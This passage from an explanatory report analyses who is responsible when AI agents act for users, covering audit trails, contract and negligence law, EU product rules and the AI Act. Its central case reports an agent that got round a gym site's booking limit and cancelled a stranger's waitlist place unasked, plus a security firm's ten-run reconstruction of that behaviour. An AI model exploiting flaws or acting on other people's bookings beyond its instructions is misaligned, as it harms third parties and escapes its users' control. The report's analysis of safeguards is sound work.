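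A usable audit trail should help show whether Dana told the agent to make the booking, as well as that the agent made it. It would link the request or email that started the run, the exact tool call, the wording of any approval prompt, who answered it, and the result the booking site returned. The trail would support the vendor if the prompt said "Wednesday" and Dana clicked yes, but it would support Dana if the vendor had turned the prompt off by default. It would also protect the restaurant if a customer changed her mind about dinner and blamed the software.

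A hosted vendor that holds the only copy of the audit trail controls the evidence in a dispute about its own product, so the customer should be able to download a copy. A user who hosts the agent herself can edit the files on her own disk, so the restaurant has no reason to trust them. Both sides would have more reason to trust records from the account host and the booking site.

To keep such a trail from becoming another archive of private mail, the vendor could store a cryptographic hash of each prompt and reply instead of the messages themselves. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. Dana could then produce her copy of the prompt, and anyone could check it against the stored code. Shapira and colleagues consider it an open question whether current agent designs can support standards for identity and authorisation, but for Dana's deposit,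 a record of what the prompt displayed and who answered it would already be a large improvement.

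## Harm to third parties and the gym booking case

If Dana's agent books the wrong evening, she can find the mistake in the log and try to correct it. Omar can't do this because he has no access to the log and sees no approval prompts. He also never accepted any terms. Another customer who loses a table to the agent may never learn that software was involved. Most of the safeguards described so far also rely on the user to notice mistakes, which works poorly when a mistake doesn't harm her and worse when she benefits from it.

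ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that an Australian man's AI agent moved him up a gym's waitlist by removing a stranger.

### What the user asked and what the agent did

Andrew Bird, head of AI at the technology company Affinda (Men's Fitness, *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*), used an OpenClaw agent with a Claude model as a personal assistant. He found booking his morning workouts a chore and asked the agent to do it (Information Age, *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*). The gym's site accepted bookings only a limited time ahead, but the agent got around the limit and reserved classes months in advance. According to the Australian cyber security response team AUSCERT (2026), nobody had instructed the agent to find or exploit a vulnerability.

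Bird, who was fourth on a waitlist, then asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent cancelled the entry of the member in first place and told Bird that it had "tested" this, that it had worked, and that he was now third. When he asked it to undo the change, it replied that it could not add the member back.

Reports differ on the wording of Bird's second request. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up, while Information Age reports that he asked whether it could. If he asked whether it could, the agent only needed to answer, and a good answer would have been "Only if someone ahead of you drops out." In both versions, Bird wanted a better place but did not ask the agent to remove anybody. He moved up one position, as did the two people between him and the member who lost their place.

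The story depends heavily on Bird's records. ABC News worked from chat logs and screenshots he supplied, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026). Many people online doubted him because his employer sells AI products. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to a request for comment, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The Hacker News identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that nobody had specified the exact version.

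### Aikido's reconstruction

Two weeks later the security company Aikido tested whether an agent would behave this way. It built an imitation gym site with the two weaknesses from Bird's account. Only the web page enforced the seven-day booking limit, so a request sent directly to the software behind the page could bypass it. The software also cancelled bookings without checking whose they were.

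Aikido ran Claude Opus 4.6 on an April version of OpenClaw ten times. The ten conversations contained 1,130 messages and tool calls, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). The agent broke the booking limit in nine runs, five of them after the user's first message. In two runs it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking before stopping on its own.

In one of those two, the site immediately gave the free place to the next person on the waitlist. The agent wrote that it should not have tested the cancellation on a real reservation and that "one real member did lose their spot". The member was invented, but the agent gave no sign in that message that it knew this.

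None of Aikido's prompts told the agent to exploit a flaw, but all ten opening prompts told it to examine the software behind the site. Several also mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for regular bookings. Aikido published no comparison with a plain request such as "Book me into Thursday's class." The nine-in-ten figure therefore covers only requests that direct the agent to the site's software. Dana would be unlikely to make such a request, and her agent might never look for a flaw.

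Ten runs also give only a rough estimate. If the runs were independent, two cancellations in ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%, at the 95% confidence level. For the booking limit, the range is about 55% to almost 100%. Aikido separately sampled 16 points at which the model had to choose what to do next, and the model's most common choice had an average probability of 96%. That figure measures how consistent the model was, regardless of whether its usual choice was good or bad.

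The setup was also dated, since OpenClaw had released 168 further versions by 25 August. Aikido ran the model without extended thinking, and the researchers said that using it would probably have led to more refusals. Steinberger said that the latest models from the leading companies usually reject such behaviour. Aikido is also not a neutral observer of OpenClaw. Its guide to securing the software, Durnas's *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, begins by advising people not to use it.

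A test on an imitation site can show that a particular model, given the opportunity, will sometimes cancel a stranger's booking without being told to. That would make Bird's account more believable but wouldn't confirm it. The test also can't show how many real booking sites have the same weakness, or how often an ordinary request would lead an agent to it.

Oliver Smith, the Aikido researcher, suggested that the model's safeguards may react too strongly to explicit requests and too weakly to indirect ones, or that the model may stop taking the ethical context into account over a long series of actions. Either problem would put third parties at risk, because a user who asks only for a better place on the list may get a stranger's booking cancelled without ever having considered it, unlike a user who explicitly requests the cancellation.

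### Who could have prevented it

The AI Incident Database names Anthropic and Steinberger as alleged developers of the system and Bird as the person who deployed it. It lists the booking software among the systems involved but doesn't list the software's maker among the developers, although the maker could probably have prevented the removal most easily.

The costs in this table are estimates, since none of the parties has published any.

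| Party | What it controlled | Missing safeguard | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (Bird) | The requests | An instruction to leave other members' bookings alone | One sentence, if he had foreseen the need |
| Configurer (also Bird) | The agent's tools, login and approval settings | Approval before any change to a booking | A click for each change |
| OpenClaw | The framework and its defaults | A default pause before cancellations on outside services | Development work and more interruptions |
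| Anthropic | The model's training | A reliable refusal to act on a stranger's booking | Research, and perhaps more refusals of harmless requests |
| Booking software maker | What the site accepts from a logged-in member | A check on whose booking the member is cancelling | Probably a small code change, plus testing |
| Gym | The choice of software and the help its staff can give | Questions to the supplier, and a way to restore a lost place | Some staff time |

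Bird, the user, had little reason to expect any of this. People who ask a receptionist about moving up a waitlist don't specify that no one should be removed to make room for them. He had more warning by his second request, because the agent had already broken the booking limit. He could have stopped there, cancelled the extra classes and asked the agent to keep to the rules. Continuing to use an agent that has just found a way around a site's limits is riskier than using it in the first place.

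Afterwards he tried to reverse the removal and had the agent email the software's maker about the flaw. The email helps future customers, but a message to the gym would have been more useful to the member who lost the place, since its staff might have been able to restore the entry. Information Age mentions no such message.

Bird configured the agent and could have required it to get approval before changing bookings. But even a clear approval prompt leaves the decision to the person who gains from the removal, so it protects a stranger less well than it protects the user's own money.

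Steinberger responded that "This can be done with any harness, not just OpenClaw" (a harness is an agent framework). He is probably right, because the idea of cancelling the entry did not come from the framework, and other frameworks can send the same request. That means other vendors have the same problem, but OpenClaw still bears some of the responsibility. A framework usually can't determine who owns a reservation, but it can detect that the user asked for a booking and that the agent is about to cancel one. A rule to catch this mismatch is easy to write if the agent uses a dedicated booking tool, but much harder if the agent composes its own requests by running commands, which OpenClaw allows without approval by default.

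Anthropic had seen signs of the problem before it released Opus 4.6 in February. In the system card, the report it publishes with a new model, it wrote that Opus 4.6 could be "overly agentic" when using a computer, taking risky actions without asking permission. Anthropic judged that none of the increases in bad behaviour it found was serious enough to affect its decision to release the model.

A developer may hesitate to make a model more cautious because customers generally prefer fewer refusals. The same system card reports that Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of a set of difficult but harmless requests, compared with 8.50% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. This does not establish that the lower refusal rate caused the overreach, and a model could in principle be both helpful with harmless requests and careful with other people's bookings.

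The maker of the booking software could have prevented the removal whatever the model, framework or user did. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor at Australian Catholic University, called the case a "textbook alignment failure" but said the real risk was the fragile software that agents find. Shafiabady also said the AI had discovered the flaw faster than a person would. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio called Bird's goal the trigger, the agent's autonomy the accelerant and the missing check the vulnerability, and thought security measures should have covered all three.

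The software maker's one reasonable complaint is that it is a small company that never decided to deal with agents, yet now has to fix weaknesses it could previously have left alone. Few gym members would ever have searched for such a flaw, so it may have done no harm for years, but agents make the search almost effortless. This helps explain why the company was slow to fix the flaw, but it is a weaker excuse for the flaw itself, because a member with a grudge and some technical knowledge could have used it too.

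The gym had the least technical control, but it was the only party with a direct relationship to both members. It could choose another supplier, and its staff could have apologised to the displaced member and offered them a place.

### The Australian government's advice

The day after the ABC report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, said the incident illustrated risks it had already described in its guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. One risk is specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. Ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make this more likely.

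ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It also recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly actions that may involve other users or outside services.

The first part of this advice would hardly have helped Bird. Booking a gym class looks like the kind of low-risk task ASD has in mind, and it was low-risk for Bird. The risk was to other members, and it came from a weakness in the site that he could not have assessed beforehand. The advice about other users is more useful. Someone deciding what to delegate could ask whether the agent will compete with other people for something scarce, such as a table, a class or an appointment, because an aggressive shortcut would then probably harm one of them.

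ASD warns online services that agents may find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and on a large scale. It tells software developers to scan their products for vulnerabilities, using AI where it helps, and to have appropriate authentication for their users. Authentication establishes who a user is, but Bird's agent was using Bird's own access, so a stronger login would not have stopped it. The site needed an authorisation check to control what each user could do. A competent scan might have found that this check was missing, so ASD's advice to scan for vulnerabilities still applies.

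### What booking sites can do

The security organisation OWASP ranked this kind of missing check first in its 2023 list of risks to the interfaces through which programs use a service. It recommends that software check permission every time it acts on a request involving a particular item, such as a reservation. Both this check and any booking limit belong on the site's server, because an agent can bypass controls that exist only on the web page. If the server had rejected dates beyond the permitted window, Bird's first request would have produced an ordinary booking or no booking.

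These protections work against a person, a simple script or an AI agent, so the site does not need to tell them apart. They also protect members who know nothing about agents. For both reasons, they are a better first investment than a system for detecting AI.

Limits on automated use, such as a cap on requests per minute, are a useful addition because they stop a program that tries thousands of cancellations. They would not have prevented the worst part of the gym case, in which the agent needed only one cancellation to remove the member at the top of the list. A cap on how many classes a member can hold at once would have done more to keep places available for others.

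Automated limits can also penalize the wrong person. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to email an OpenClaw agent and try to extract a secret. The secret never leaked, but the more than 6,000 incoming emails and the agent's rapid requests triggered Google's fraud detection. Google suspended the agent's Gmail account, and restoring it took three days. A clinic or restaurant that automatically suspends customers should give them a quick way to reach a person, particularly if a suspension cancels existing bookings.

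Sites can also make a wrongful cancellation easier to discover and repair. Bird's agent could remove a member but not restore one, so a single mistaken request had a lasting effect. A site could email members whenever a booking or waitlist entry disappears, with a link to object, and hold the place for a few minutes before offering it to someone else. That would slow the waitlist slightly and might leave a place empty if the cancellation came just before a class. But the person who lost the place is the most likely to spot a mistake, and she can count only on the site to tell her about the cancellation, because she has no connection with the agent or its owner.

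### Whether a site may refuse a user's agent

A site that doesn't trust agents may prefer to keep them out altogether. The main dispute over this is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI tool that can shop for the user. *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the dispute became public in November 2025. A court then granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the tool from buying things on Amazon while the lawsuit continued.

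On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, lifted that order. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed in arguing that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. They reasoned that the person using such an agent, not Perplexity, accesses the site, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

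Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerned only the temporary order. The lawsuit continued after the August ruling, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

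A ruling on a temporary order is too narrow to support Rijo's conclusion that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The court assessed whether Amazon was likely to succeed under hacking laws, and lifting an order against Perplexity does not by itself require Amazon to serve Perplexity's tool. A site could still try to block agents technically, or forbid them in its terms and close the accounts of customers who break the rule. The ruling does not settle whether those measures would survive a legal challenge, and it does not bind courts in Australia.

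There are good arguments on both sides of the wider dispute over whether sites should ban agents. A site has to deal with mistaken orders, complaints and refunds, and it may have no contract with the company whose software caused them. If a restaurant loses tables to agents that book five and cancel four, a ban protects its other customers. But a large retailer may also want a ban to keep out a rival's assistant that compares prices or ignores advertisements. Some people with disabilities may need an agent to use a site at all, and a general ban would exclude them along with careless users.

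A site can avoid much of this conflict by setting rules for what visitors do. The restaurant could limit every customer to one booking per evening and charge for late cancellations, whether a person or a program made the booking. Under Zhang and Xu's certification scheme, it could also block agents that behave badly while still admitting others.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning helps users who want to choose their own software, but it could also make them look more responsible for what that software does. If the user is the visitor, then Bird visited the gym's site and a stranger's entry disappeared during his visit. His case differs from the one before the court because Perplexity's customers were buying goods they were free to buy themselves, while no gym member had permission to cancel another member's place. A right to send an agent would not include a right to have it do things the user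 may not do in person.

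## Who is liable in law

The gym member who lost a waitlist place to the agent cannot sue it, because only a legal person can be liable. "Software is not a legal person," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC News. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* lists the user, the gym, OpenClaw's developers and the company behind the model as possible defendants. The maker of the booking software could also be a defendant.

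A business is generally not liable for an employee who acts outside the course of their employment, or for a human agent who exceeds the authority they have or appear to have. *Agentic AI*, an early 2026 analysis by the Australian law firm Mallesons, explains that AI agents are IT systems, not employees or agents in this legal sense. The firm therefore advises organisations to assume that they will be liable for whatever their AI agents do.

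A vendor, unlike its software, can be a legal agent. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, consider a company that acts as agent for customers who shop through its software. The company would owe its customers fiduciary duties, including loyalty to their interests, and purchases within its authority would bind them. Dana could then argue that she had authorised only a dinner on Thursday. The restaurant could reply that it was entitled to rely on a booking that looked normal. Vendors have good reason to avoid this role, which is hard to reconcile with terms that make the customer responsible for every action.

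### When a booking binds the user

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted. If Dana and the restaurant are both in Massachusetts, the relevant provision is the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, under which the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The Act's definition of an electronic agent covers programs that act without a person's review. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the US law firm Proskauer, concludes that AI agents arguably meet this definition.

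The Act's official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool and makes whoever uses it responsible for the results. A contract normally requires intention, which, according to the comment, comes from programming and using the machine. Dana used the machine, so the Wednesday booking probably binds her even if she never saw it.

A federal statute, E-SIGN, supports the same result less directly. Under E-SIGN, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision does not specify when an action is attributable to someone. E-SIGN defines "person" as an individual or one of various kinds of organisation, so the software cannot be the party to the contract. New York never adopted UETA, and its own statute has no express rule on electronic agents. Proskauer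 thinks a court there might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance.

Attribution is easiest when the same person programs and uses the software, but Dana only used hers. Proskauer gives the example of a developer who programs an agent to buy from a preferred retailer even when the user could get better value elsewhere, so that the intention behind the programming differs from the user's. The firm doubts that a small difference would shift liability to the developer, but thinks a larger one could raise harder questions. UETA's 1999 comment mentions programs that might one day learn from experience, and leaves courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

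UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in December 2024, is a template that has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it. UNCITRAL adds that an unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to prevent attribution, so Dana could not escape the booking merely by showing that she had not expected Wednesday.

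*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case, is one of the few court decisions on mistakes by automated traders. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. A majority of the Court of Appeal examined what the programmer had known when writing the trading program, and held that the trades were valid. That approach works for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer decided how the model should read Omar's email.

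### Undoing the wrong date

UETA gives individuals a way out of some mistaken transactions. Section 10(2), which Massachusetts has enacted in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10*, applies to errors in automated transactions on these conditions:

1. An individual made an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent.
2. That electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
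3. On learning of the error, the individual promptly told the other person about it and said that she had not intended to be bound.
4. She took reasonable steps to return what she had received, or to destroy it if the other person asked.
5. She had not used it or benefited from it.

The provision ordinarily covers a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a site with no confirmation page. Stern and Greenwood apply it more broadly, arguing that customers can also reverse a purchase if their own shopping agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, takes a similar view. On this reading, Dana could cancel the Wednesday booking and recover her deposit if her assistant had never shown her an approval prompt.

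The wording does not fit this reading well, because the section covers an individual's error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and this error came from Dana's own agent. Under the official comment, the section applies only to human error, and other rules govern mistakes by electronic agents. Dana could argue that the error was hers, since the comment elsewhere treats what a person's electronic agent does as that person's own act. But she would still have to show that the restaurant's site gave her no chance to correct it. A confirmation page would probably defeat her claim, unless a court decided that a page shown only to her software gave her no real opportunity. Stern and Greenwood describe the implications of these rules as largely untested.

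The broader reading would also be unfair to the restaurant, which would have to return the deposit because Dana's vendor had left out a prompt. According to the official comment, the section is meant to encourage businesses that deal with customers through machines to build in safeguards. A restaurant can add a confirmation page to its own site, but it has no influence over Dana's assistant.

Section 10(1) also lets a party avoid a transaction if both parties agreed on a security procedure for catching errors, only that party followed it, and the other would have caught the error by following it too. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* gives the example of a spending limit that a consumer and a retailer set for the consumer's agent. A limit that Dana gives only to her assistant would not count, because the restaurant has not agreed to it, and no spending limit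 would catch a booking for the wrong day at the expected price. She would be better protected by a site that had agreed to text her the date and wait for her reply before taking the deposit. If the site skipped that step, she could probably avoid the booking.

Otherwise, the general law of mistake applies. Under the usual American rule, as Stern and Greenwood summarise it, a party who alone made a mistake can escape the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract, it had a material effect that harmed her, and she did not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

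Dana can probably show that the date was a basic assumption and that the wrong one harmed her. She will have more trouble showing that she did not bear the risk of the mistake, since her vendor's terms warned her that the agent could make errors and she used it anyway. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because Wednesday looked like any other booking to the restaurant and enforcing an 80-dollar deposit is hardly unconscionable. Her case would be much stronger if the agent had added a note such as "Looking forward to Thursday", because the restaurant would have had reason to notice the mistake. Stern and Greenwood make a similar point about an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, and mentions a conference in Paris, Texas.

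Dana might also dispute the payment. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* reports that Regulation E, the US rule on electronic fund transfers, has no clear framework for an agent that exceeds or misreads its instructions. The article predicts more chargebacks that merchants will struggle to contest, which will lead some merchants to block agents. A successful chargeback would return Dana's money, but the restaurant would lose the payment despite having done nothing wrong.

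### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision on a company's chatbot comes from Canada. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and the company refused to pay. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said.

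In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Its decisions do not bind other courts, but Mallesons bases its advice to Australian businesses partly on this one.

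Moffatt was a customer who relied on a business's software, but in the dinner case the software acts for the customer, Dana. By the same reasoning, if Air Canada is responsible for what its chatbot tells a passenger, Dana may be responsible for what her agent tells the restaurant. There are reasons to treat her more leniently. Air Canada chose the chatbot to serve its business, knew its own fare rules and could test the chatbot's answers against them, while Dana cannot test how her assistant will read next week's mail. Omar would probably have no claim if he turned up on the wrong evening, because courts do not normally enforce social invitations.

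Dana could use the decision against her vendor if the assistant gave her false information. Suppose it tells her that the deposit is refundable until Thursday afternoon, and she delays cancelling because of that. The vendor would be in much the same position as Air Canada, except that the vendor didn't set the refund policy and its terms warn her to check.

### Whether disclaimers are enforceable

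A vendor's disclaimer cannot bind people who never agreed to it. If an agent forwards Omar's private message to a competitor, the vendor cannot defend against his claim by citing terms that only Dana accepted. Contracts between a vendor and a business customer also "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS. The firm adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a party that designed the agent or controlled it in practice.

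According to Proskauer, US courts will probably look first to the vendor's terms in a dispute between vendor and user. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce online terms that are too hard to find or unconscionable, meaning extremely one-sided. Future of Privacy Forum notes that a disclaimer placing all responsibility on the user may be open to challenge as unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood argue that vendors cannot disclaim the right to reverse an agent's errors, because UETA does not let parties contract out of section 10(2). They are right that parties cannot contract out of the section, but this helps Dana only if the section covers her agent's error.

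The United Kingdom gives consumers stronger protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and it cannot exclude that duty in a consumer contract. Unfair terms do not bind the consumer. Dana would have to show that a business whose assistant turns "Thursday" into "Wednesday" failed to take reasonable care. She might not succeed, because even a carefully built assistant will sometimes make mistakes.

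EU law also makes unfair standard terms unenforceable against consumers. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a consumer whose digital service does not match the contract can ask the supplier to fix it or reduce the price, and can end the contract if the fault is more serious. The directive leaves compensation for losses such as the deposit to each country's law.

Dana may not qualify for these protections, however, because she is a consultant arranging dinner with a client. UK law defines a consumer as an individual acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession. If Dana uses the assistant mostly for work, a court could treat her as a business even though the vendor sold her the service on its consumer terms.

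### Negligence and computer misuse

In Australia, Andrew Bird could face a civil claim for carelessness or, in theory, a criminal charge. Mallesons knew of no Australian case about liability for an AI agent, so either would depend on general law.

Under civil liability statutes in states such as New South Wales and Victoria, negligence depends on whether a risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and whether a reasonable person would have taken precautions. Courts weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it. Few people would have foreseen the removal, but Bird had some warning from the earlier breach of the booking limit, and an instruction to prevent it would have been easy to add.

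The standard may rise as such incidents become better known. ASD's advice that a person should review an agent's actions came too late to count against Bird, but a court could consider it when judging later users. Andrew Kay of Illumio told Information Age that people who run AI models always need independent safeguards and monitoring, and cannot rely solely on the model's understanding of what is appropriate. That is a security specialist's view of good practice, and a court might expect less of someone using an agent to book a workout.

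Even if Bird was careless, the displaced member would have trouble recovering anything from him. Negligence law mainly compensates for injury and damage to property, and a lost place on a waitlist is neither. A negligence claim would be much more realistic if an agent cancelled a stranger's hospital appointment, because that could cause a physical injury. The gym member's simplest claim is probably against the gym, which must provide its services with due care and skill under the Australian Consumer Law. The gym could then try to recover from its software supplier. No one is likely to pay more than the price of the missed class.

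A criminal charge would depend on what Bird knew. The main Commonwealth offence of modifying computer data without authority requires that the person knew the change was unauthorised. Bird learned of the cancellation from the agent's report, after it had happened. If he had then told the agent to remove the next member too, he would have struggled to claim that he didn't know the removal was unauthorised.

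*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a responsibility gap that arises when a user gives a lawful instruction, the agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody has the guilty mind that the offence requires. The paper is mainly about agents that hire people to carry out tasks. Krook proposes to fill the gap with liability based on intent, recklessness or, for risks that are common knowledge, no fault. Users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards would commit an intent-based offence. Developers would face strict liability for harm to the public and for systemic risks.

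Strict liability for users would encourage caution, but it seems excessive for Bird because it would make him guilty of an offence for a risk that few people knew about, unless a court decided that agents were already well known for taking shortcuts. It would also give the displaced member no compensation. Recklessness fits better, because the prosecution would have to prove that he realised the agent might harm another member and went ahead anyway. The earlier breach of the booking limit would then be important evidence.

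Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, PYMNTS reports. If the gym had been in California, neither Bird nor Anthropic could have used that defence, but the displaced member would still have had to prove a claim such as negligence. Bird and Anthropic could still have argued that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was more at fault. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that counts as reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards become firmer.

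If an agent gets past a site's controls, the appeals court's reasoning in the Perplexity case makes the user a more obvious defendant than the vendor under US federal hacking law. However, the main federal offence requires intentional access.

### Defective products in the European Union

A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that a business places on the EU market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. Agents already on sale remain under national rules implementing a 1985 directive, although a substantial modification can make an existing product count as new. Vendors update hosted agents constantly, so courts may have to decide which updates are substantial.

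Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the vendor's cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. These powers could help a customer whose vendor holds the only detailed log. The company cannot exclude its liability by contract.

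The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and most mistakes by mail and booking agents fall outside them.

| Loss | Does the new directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A forfeited restaurant deposit | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A private message sent to the wrong person | Not the loss of privacy itself |
| Permanently deleted family correspondence | Yes, if a defect caused the deletion and the loss has a monetary value |
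| Deleted mail that the user can restore free of charge | Normally no, because she has lost nothing |
| Deleted mail that the user also needed for work | No, even if she used it privately as well |
| An injury after an agent cancels a medical appointment | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused it |

Dana would therefore gain little, because her deposit is a financial loss and, as a consultant, she uses her inbox at least partly for work. Someone with a purely private mailbox is better protected if an agent deletes their email.

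The directive would help such a person even if a stranger's prompt injection had caused the deletion, because a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability for a defective product. The user would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The vendor could argue that no agent resists every attack, but this defence would be weak if it had left out protections that its competitors used.

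The directive does not cover free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the OpenClaw Foundation is probably exempt. A company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product is not exempt, and is liable for defects in both the open-source part and its own. Customers who buy a hosted version could therefore have a claim that people who install the free version lack. The division is sensible in one respect, because the paid supplier can test the software, change its defaults and insure itself. But it gives the least protection to hobbyists, who also have the least help with configuration.

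Omar has a better remedy under data protection law if the agent leaks his message. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, but Dana was writing to a client, so she may be responsible for how her agent handles his personal data. Omar can claim compensation for damage that a breach causes, including distress. The vendor may also be liable if it broke its own duties. Omar would have to show both a breach and actual damage, and one misdirected email does not always prove either.

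### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and regulators can fine those that break it. The Act contains no general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The Act divides duties mainly between "providers", who develop an AI system or have one developed and supply it under their own name, and "deployers", who use it under their own authority. Someone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. If Bird had booked his gym classes in the EU, he would not have had a deployer's duties. Dana would probably be a deployer when her agent arranges dinner with a client, but not when it books a table for her husband's birthday.

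The difference would have little practical effect on her, because most deployer duties in the Act apply only to high-risk systems, and a dinner assistant is unlikely to be one. Deployers of high-risk systems, which normally include agents that screen job applications, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

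The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most other provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that uses an agent in hiring should check which date applies to it.

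The rule most relevant to Omar concerns disclosure and was set for August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The rule also covers open-source systems. As with Anthropic's disclosure rule, it is unclear how this one applies to email. An assistant that only drafts a reply for Dana may not be interacting directly with Omar, but the argument that it is becomes stronger if it sends the reply without her. The duty falls on the provider, so Omar's complaint would be about the product's design rather than Dana's conduct.

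### Regulators in the UK, Singapore and the United States

In the UK, vendors of shopping agents must comply with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. *AI shopping agents*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that an agent must give the consumer important information before a purchase, including the total price, the seller's identity and any right to cancel. If the agent omits any of this information, the vendor may be breaking the law even if nobody is harmed. A vendor also commits a misleading commercial practice if its agent gets a consumer's instructions wrong and this leads the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

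Suppose Dana's assistant asks her to approve a table without mentioning that the deposit is non-refundable. If she counts as a consumer, this looks like the omission CMS describes. The rule on misleading practices is harder to apply to an agent that books without asking her, because she may not have made any decision that a misleading practice could distort. American consumer law has a similar problem, since its advertising and disclosure rules assume that a person is deliberating somewhere in the transaction, as The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* points out. An assistant can read a restaurant's refund terms in full without Dana learning anything about them.

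Singapore's IMDA has issued a 2026 framework specifically for agents. It asks organisations to limit risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. This is closer than most legislation to how vendors, configurers and users divide the work in practice. But the framework is voluntary and gives someone like Dana no new right to her deposit. It may be most useful in law as evidence of what a careful company would do.

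The US Federal Trade Commission is using its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices. According to CBS News, it confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An inquiry is not a finding that either company broke the law, but it could affect agents if the agency compared what vendors promise about approval and safeguards with what their products do. Stern and Greenwood suggested in 2025 that state attorneys general might investigate in the same way if agents' mistakes harmed enough customers.

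### Two proposals for dividing responsibility

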